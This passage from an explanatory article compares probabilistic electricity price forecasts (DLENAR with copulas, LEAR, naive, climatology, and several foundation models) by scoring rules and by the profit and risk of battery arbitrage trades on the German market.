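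Hirsch and Ziel also tested simpler forecasts. "Climatology" draws days at random from the past. The naive forecast adds past errors to last week's prices. LEAR is a standard linear regression model, and they added either whole days of past errors or errors drawn from a multivariate normal distribution to its predictions. The table gives average scores for some of the forecasts, and lower is better. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures only the marginals.

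| Forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climatology | 56.3 | 291.1 | 9.07 |
| Naive | 29.2 | 160.6 | 5.42 |
| LEAR, past errors | 13.5 | 79.2 | 3.02 |
| DLENAR, independent | 10.8 | 65.0 | 3.27 |
| DLENAR, one matrix | 10.8 | 62.7 | 2.60 |
| DLENAR, weekday matrices | 10.8 | 62.7 | 2.59 |

The copula improved DLENAR's energy score by 3.5% and its variogram score by 21%. Using a separate matrix for each day of the week added almost nothing, perhaps because each matrix had only a seventh of the data. Independent DLENAR has much better marginals than LEAR with past errors and beats it on the energy score, but LEAR's errors keep their real dependence between hours, and it does better on the variogram score.

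### Profits and forecast risk

The DLENAR forecasts earned the most for owners who maximise expected profit. The three versions have identical average prices, so the copula does not affect the schedule.

For owners who maximise CVaR at the 75% or 90% level, LEAR with past errors earned the most and LEAR with normal errors came second, although both have worse marginals than DLENAR. At the less cautious 50% level, DLENAR with one matrix earned the most.

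LEAR's higher profits came with more risk than its forecasts had implied. The next table shows how often the day's profit fell below the forecast's 10% quantile, which should happen on 10% of days. The battery takes four hours to charge, makes one cycle a day and is traded to maximise CVaR at the 90% level.

| Forecast | Days below the forecast 10% quantile |
|---|---|
| Climatology | 7% |
| Naive | 41% |
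| LEAR, past errors | 32% |
| LEAR, normal errors | 22% |
| DLENAR, independent | 25% |
| DLENAR, one matrix | 17% |
| DLENAR, weekday matrices | 17% |

Hirsch and Ziel print these results as deviations from 10%, but the signs have opposite meanings in their caption and their text. The text must be right, because under the caption's meaning the naive forecast's rate would be 31 points below 10%, and a rate cannot be negative.

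An owner who relies on a forecast that understates risk will accept trades they would reject with a better forecast. In a market where buying low and selling high usually pays, those extra trades raise total profit, but the owner takes more risk than intended. Even the best DLENAR versions had too many bad days. With 1,831 independent days, the standard error of a 10% rate is only 0.7 percentage points, so chance can't explain a rate of 17%. The optimiser may have added to the bad days by favouring trades whose risk the forecast understates.

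Independent scenarios probably led to more bad surprises than correlated ones because a four-hour battery has to buy in at least four hours and sell in at least four others. Independence overstates the risk of a single price difference, but it can understate the risk of a difference between averages over several hours. Suppose prices have standard deviations of €20, with correlations of 0.9 within the buying hours and within the selling hours, and 0.4 between the two groups. The difference between the average selling price and the average buying price then has a standard deviation of €20.5. Independent scenarios put it at €14.1, because independent errors in neighbouring hours mostly cancel. Independence would overstate the risk of this schedule only if the correlation between the groups exceeded 0.675.

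The number of orders affects the measured value of a copula. Hirsch and Ziel compared one buying and one selling order with up to 24 orders for a battery that charges in one hour. The extra orders raised profits for cautious owners, most with the climatology and independent DLENAR forecasts at the 90% level. With one pair of orders, an owner can only make the trade or stay out, so that test overstated how much DLENAR gained from modelling dependence.

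### Orders based on hourly quantiles

Many studies of price forecasts use a simpler strategy that needs only marginal forecasts. Uniejewski introduced it in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023). In the version that Hirsch and Ziel analyse, the trader

1. picks the hours with the lowest and highest median forecasts, with the buying hour first,
2. offers to buy at any price up to the (1 − α) quantile for the first hour, and to sell at any price down to the α quantile for the second,
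3. trades only if the market accepts both orders.

A smaller α gives looser limits and more trades. In some earlier studies, the market could accept one order without the other, and the trader then had to correct the battery's charge in a later market.

The limits make expected profit depend on the copula. In this example, the prices again have means of €90 and €100 and standard deviations of €20, and α is 25%.

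| Correlation | Chance that both orders are accepted | Expected profit with limits | Expected profit without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | €15.2 | €10 |
| 0.4 | 53% | €11.7 | €10 |
| 0.8 | 50% | €7.5 | €10 |

If the prices are independent, the limits help by rejecting many trades that would have lost money. If the prices rise and fall together, a high price in the buying hour usually comes with a high price in the selling hour, so the buying limit often rejects a trade that would have been profitable. Correlation makes the unlimited trade safer without reducing its expected profit, but a strategy based on separate limits can't take advantage of this. The "loop bid" offered by the European exchange EPEX SPOT avoids this problem because it depends on the combined cash flow of the two orders.

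A related strategy places unlimited orders but picks the hours by subtracting a high quantile of the buying price from a low quantile of the selling price. At the 5% level, this difference is −€55.8 for the same two hours. The 5% quantile of the profit is −€10.8 with a correlation of 0.8, and would be −€36.5 if the two prices were independent. Subtracting the quantiles gives a lower figure because it amounts to assuming that the prices always move in opposite directions.

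### How a forecast that is too wide can earn more

The quantile strategy can also reward a dishonest forecast. Hirsch and Ziel write its expected profit as the probability that both orders are accepted, times the average profit of an accepted trade. A forecast that is too wide has looser limits, which raises the first factor and lowers the second. If AP is the acceptance probability and EP the average profit per accepted trade, the change in expected profit is

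AP × (change in EP) + (change in AP) × (new EP).

The first term is negative and the second positive, so the result depends on the prices. The table gives the result for independent normal prices in two of Hirsch and Ziel's settings.

| Mean prices and true standard deviation | α | Forecast standard deviation | Trades accepted | Profit per accepted trade | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
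| €50 and €100, €10 | 25% | Correct | 56% | €58.5 | €32.9 |
| €50 and €100, €10 | 25% | Doubled | 83% | €53.5 | €44.5 |
| €90 and €100, €20 | 5% | Correct | 90% | €14.3 | €12.9 |
| €90 and €100, €20 | 5% | Doubled | 99.9% | €10.1 | €10.1 |
| €90 and €100, €20 | 5% | Halved | 63% | €24.3 | €15.4 |

In both settings, a wrong forecast does better than the true one. In the first setting, nearly every trade is profitable, so the limits mostly rule out good trades. Doubling the forecast's standard deviation loses €2.8 because the trades are less profitable, but gains €14.3 because there are more of them. In the second setting, many trades lose money, and a forecast that is too narrow does best.

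The trader could get the same gains by keeping an honest forecast and choosing a better α. If a study fixes α and ranks forecasts by profit, the ranking partly depends on which forecast's errors happen to offset a badly chosen α. Forecasters avoid this problem by using strictly proper scores, which have their best expected value only when the forecast is the true distribution.

In the German data, the market accepted fewer trades than independence would imply. The two DLENAR versions with copulas predicted the acceptance rate best.

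### Profit as a test of forecasts

Unlimited orders remove the reward for wide forecasts, but profit is still a poor measure of forecast quality. If the owner of a one-hour battery maximises expected profit, the result depends only on which two hours the owner picks using the forecast. A forecast that leads to the right two hours could be badly wrong about every other hour and still earn as much as a perfect one. With a four-hour battery, the same forecast could do very badly because the owner would also need to trade in other hours.

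Maximising CVaR uses more of the forecast, but very different forecasts can still lead to the same result. Two prices with standard deviations of €20 and a correlation of 0.8 have a difference with a standard deviation of €12.6, as do two independent prices with standard deviations of €8.9. The variogram score likewise does not distinguish narrow marginals from correlation.

Profits in practice also differ little between forecasting models. In *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, Lipiecki and Weron (2026) compared 11 models on the German market from 2021 to 2025. Their battery held one megawatt-hour, and they subtracted €25 per trade for its running costs and wear. The table shows six of the models. In the last two columns, the trader set price limits at the ends of the forecast's 90% or 50% interval.

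| Model | CRPS | Profit, no limits | Profit, 90% limits | Profit, 50% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | €131,919 | €121,026 | €80,768 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.33 | €132,716 | €125,903 | €85,416 |
| DDNN-JSU | 10.70 | €130,434 | €122,825 | €86,123 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | €129,689 | €122,257 | €85,528 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 14.26 | €124,305 | €98,639 | €56,884 |
| Moirai-2 | 16.20 | €121,823 | €115,909 | €72,350 |

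Without limits, forecasts with a lower CRPS generally earn more, but profits differ much less than CRPS does. Moirai-2's CRPS is 77% higher than TabPFN-3's, yet its profit is only 8% lower. A trader with perfect knowledge of the prices would have earned €143,474. With limits, the ranking changes: at the 50% setting, Chronos-2 earned 6% more than TabPFN-3 despite a 29% higher CRPS, and DDNN-JSU, a neural network designed for electricity prices, earned the most.

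TimesFM-2.5's low profits with limits may be partly due to its output format. Its profits were the same at the 90% and 80% settings, and again at 70% and 60%. This suggests that it supplied only quantiles at multiples of 10%, so Lipiecki and Weron had to use tighter limits than intended at some settings.

Other measures of accuracy can be even less closely related to profit. In *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets* (2025), Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski evaluated 192 forecasts and found that two standard measures of average error were only weakly correlated with battery revenue. Measures of how well a forecast matched the shape of the day's price curve were more strongly correlated with it. Battery trading depends on identifying the cheap and expensive hours, and an error that raises every price equally doesn't change how the hours rank.

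### Testing the forecast risk of a trade

Hirsch and Ziel propose testing whether the objective the owner maximised, such as CVaR, was forecast accurately. Comparing each model's forecast with the profit from its own trades could be misleading, because each model leads to different trades and one could look accurate only because its trades were easy to predict.

They therefore fix the trades that one model chose and use every model to forecast the risk of those trades. No score for CVaR alone is guaranteed to rank the true value best, so they score value-at-risk and CVaR jointly. They also score value-at-risk on its own with the pinball loss. For a 10% quantile, this loss is the distance between the forecast quantile and the actual profit, multiplied by 0.1 if the profit is above the forecast and by 0.9 if it is below. They then use a Diebold–Mariano test to check whether another model forecast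 the risk significantly better than the one that chose the trades. If so, the battery's owner has reason to distrust those trades.

The DLENAR models forecast the risk best, whichever model had chosen the trades. For one-hour and two-hour batteries, independent DLENAR was more accurate on trades chosen with the copula, and DLENAR with the copula was more accurate on trades chosen without it. This may be because the optimiser tends to choose trades whose risk its own model underestimates, and a model with different errors is less likely to underestimate the risk of the same trades. With a four-hour battery and two cycles a day, each DLENAR model was best at forecasting the risk of its own trades.

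Climatology had by far the worst CRPS, but it forecast the risk of LEAR's trades surprisingly well, especially for very cautious owners. This test showed that the LEAR forecasts understated the risk of those trades, which was not apparent from their high profits.

The test covers only the hours of the chosen trades. It can't show whether the owner missed a better trade in other hours or was right to leave the battery idle.
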